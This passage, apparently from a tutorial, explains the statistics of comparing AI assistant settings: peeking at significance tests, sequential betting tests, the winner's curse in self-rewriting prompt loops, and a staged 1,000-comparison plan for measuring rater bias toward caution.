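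Checking the width repeatedly does little harm, because the width hardly depends on which setting is ahead. But stopping as soon as one setting has a statistically significant lead increases the chance of picking a false winner. If two settings are equally good, an operator who runs an ordinary 5% test after every 100 answers, up to 1,000, will find a winner about 19% of the time.

Some tests remain valid however often the operator checks them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes one that works like a series of bets. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half the current total on the new version in each comparison. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the two versions are equally good, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the operator can accept the new version if the total gets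 that high. But with bets this large, the total tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of the time. Finding small improvements requires smaller bets and more comparisons.

### Testing the winner again

The winner of a noisy contest usually looks better than it is because luck helped it win, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose an operator compares each of 20 new prompts with the current one 50 times, and all 21 are equally good. The new prompt that wins most often will win about 63% of its comparisons by chance.

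Hu and Tang measured this effect in Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept each version that scored better. With 16 test questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on new questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the exaggeration on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not reliably improve the final version.

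The problem extends beyond AI. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science* and found that 53 used an evaluation method prone to this problem.

### A plan for 1,000 comparisons

Suppose the operator can pay for 1,000 human comparisons on the caution dial and suspects that raters are biased toward caution. That is well above the break-even point of 300 comparisons for a floor of 0.05, so it's worth measuring the bias. The operator recruits 100 raters from varied backgrounds and asks each to make ten comparisons, using a new prompt for almost every comparison and randomizing the order of the replies. Using paid raters also spares live users the worse replies that wide pairs produce.

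| Stage | Comparisons | What raters compare | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 200 | 0 with 0.5, and 0.5 with 1 | 0.04 on the dial |
| Search | 400 | Settings 0.2 above and below the pilot's estimate | 0.025, combined with the pilot |
| Bias | 300 | Equally good replies that are 0.5 apart on the dial | 0.03 |
| Check | 100 | The chosen setting with the current one | 5 percentage points in the share of wins |

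AI verdicts are cheap enough to add at every stage. The operator can use the AI judge's scores to group prompts before choosing which ones to show people. If ρ² is at least 0.4 in the pilot, the operator can also use the verdicts to correct the estimates. Within a stage, earlier answers don't affect the choice of pair, so the standard method applies.

If raters favor caution as much as in the earlier example, the pilot and search will give an estimate of about 0.45. In the bias stage, raters will choose the more cautious reply about 55% of the time, which implies a shift of 0.05. The operator subtracts this shift and sets the dial to 0.40.

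The final setting has a typical error of about 0.04, including error from differences between raters. Spending all 1,000 comparisons on the search would leave an error of about 0.05, nearly all of it from the bias. If the raters were unbiased, the longer search would be better, with an error of about 0.02. The plan gives up some precision in that case to protect against the bias.

The last 100 comparisons can reveal a large mistake but can't confirm a small improvement. If the current setting is 0.80, these raters will prefer 0.40 about 62% of the time. If the current setting is 0.50, they will be evenly split between it and 0.40, because their preference for caution cancels out the benefit of the change.

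The 95% interval extends about 0.08 on each side of the chosen setting. That is precise enough if only errors above 0.10 matter, but narrowing it to 0.05 on each side would take about two and a half times the budget. If experts can't find equally good pairs, the operator should add the 300 comparisons to the search and report the suspected floor alongside the interval.
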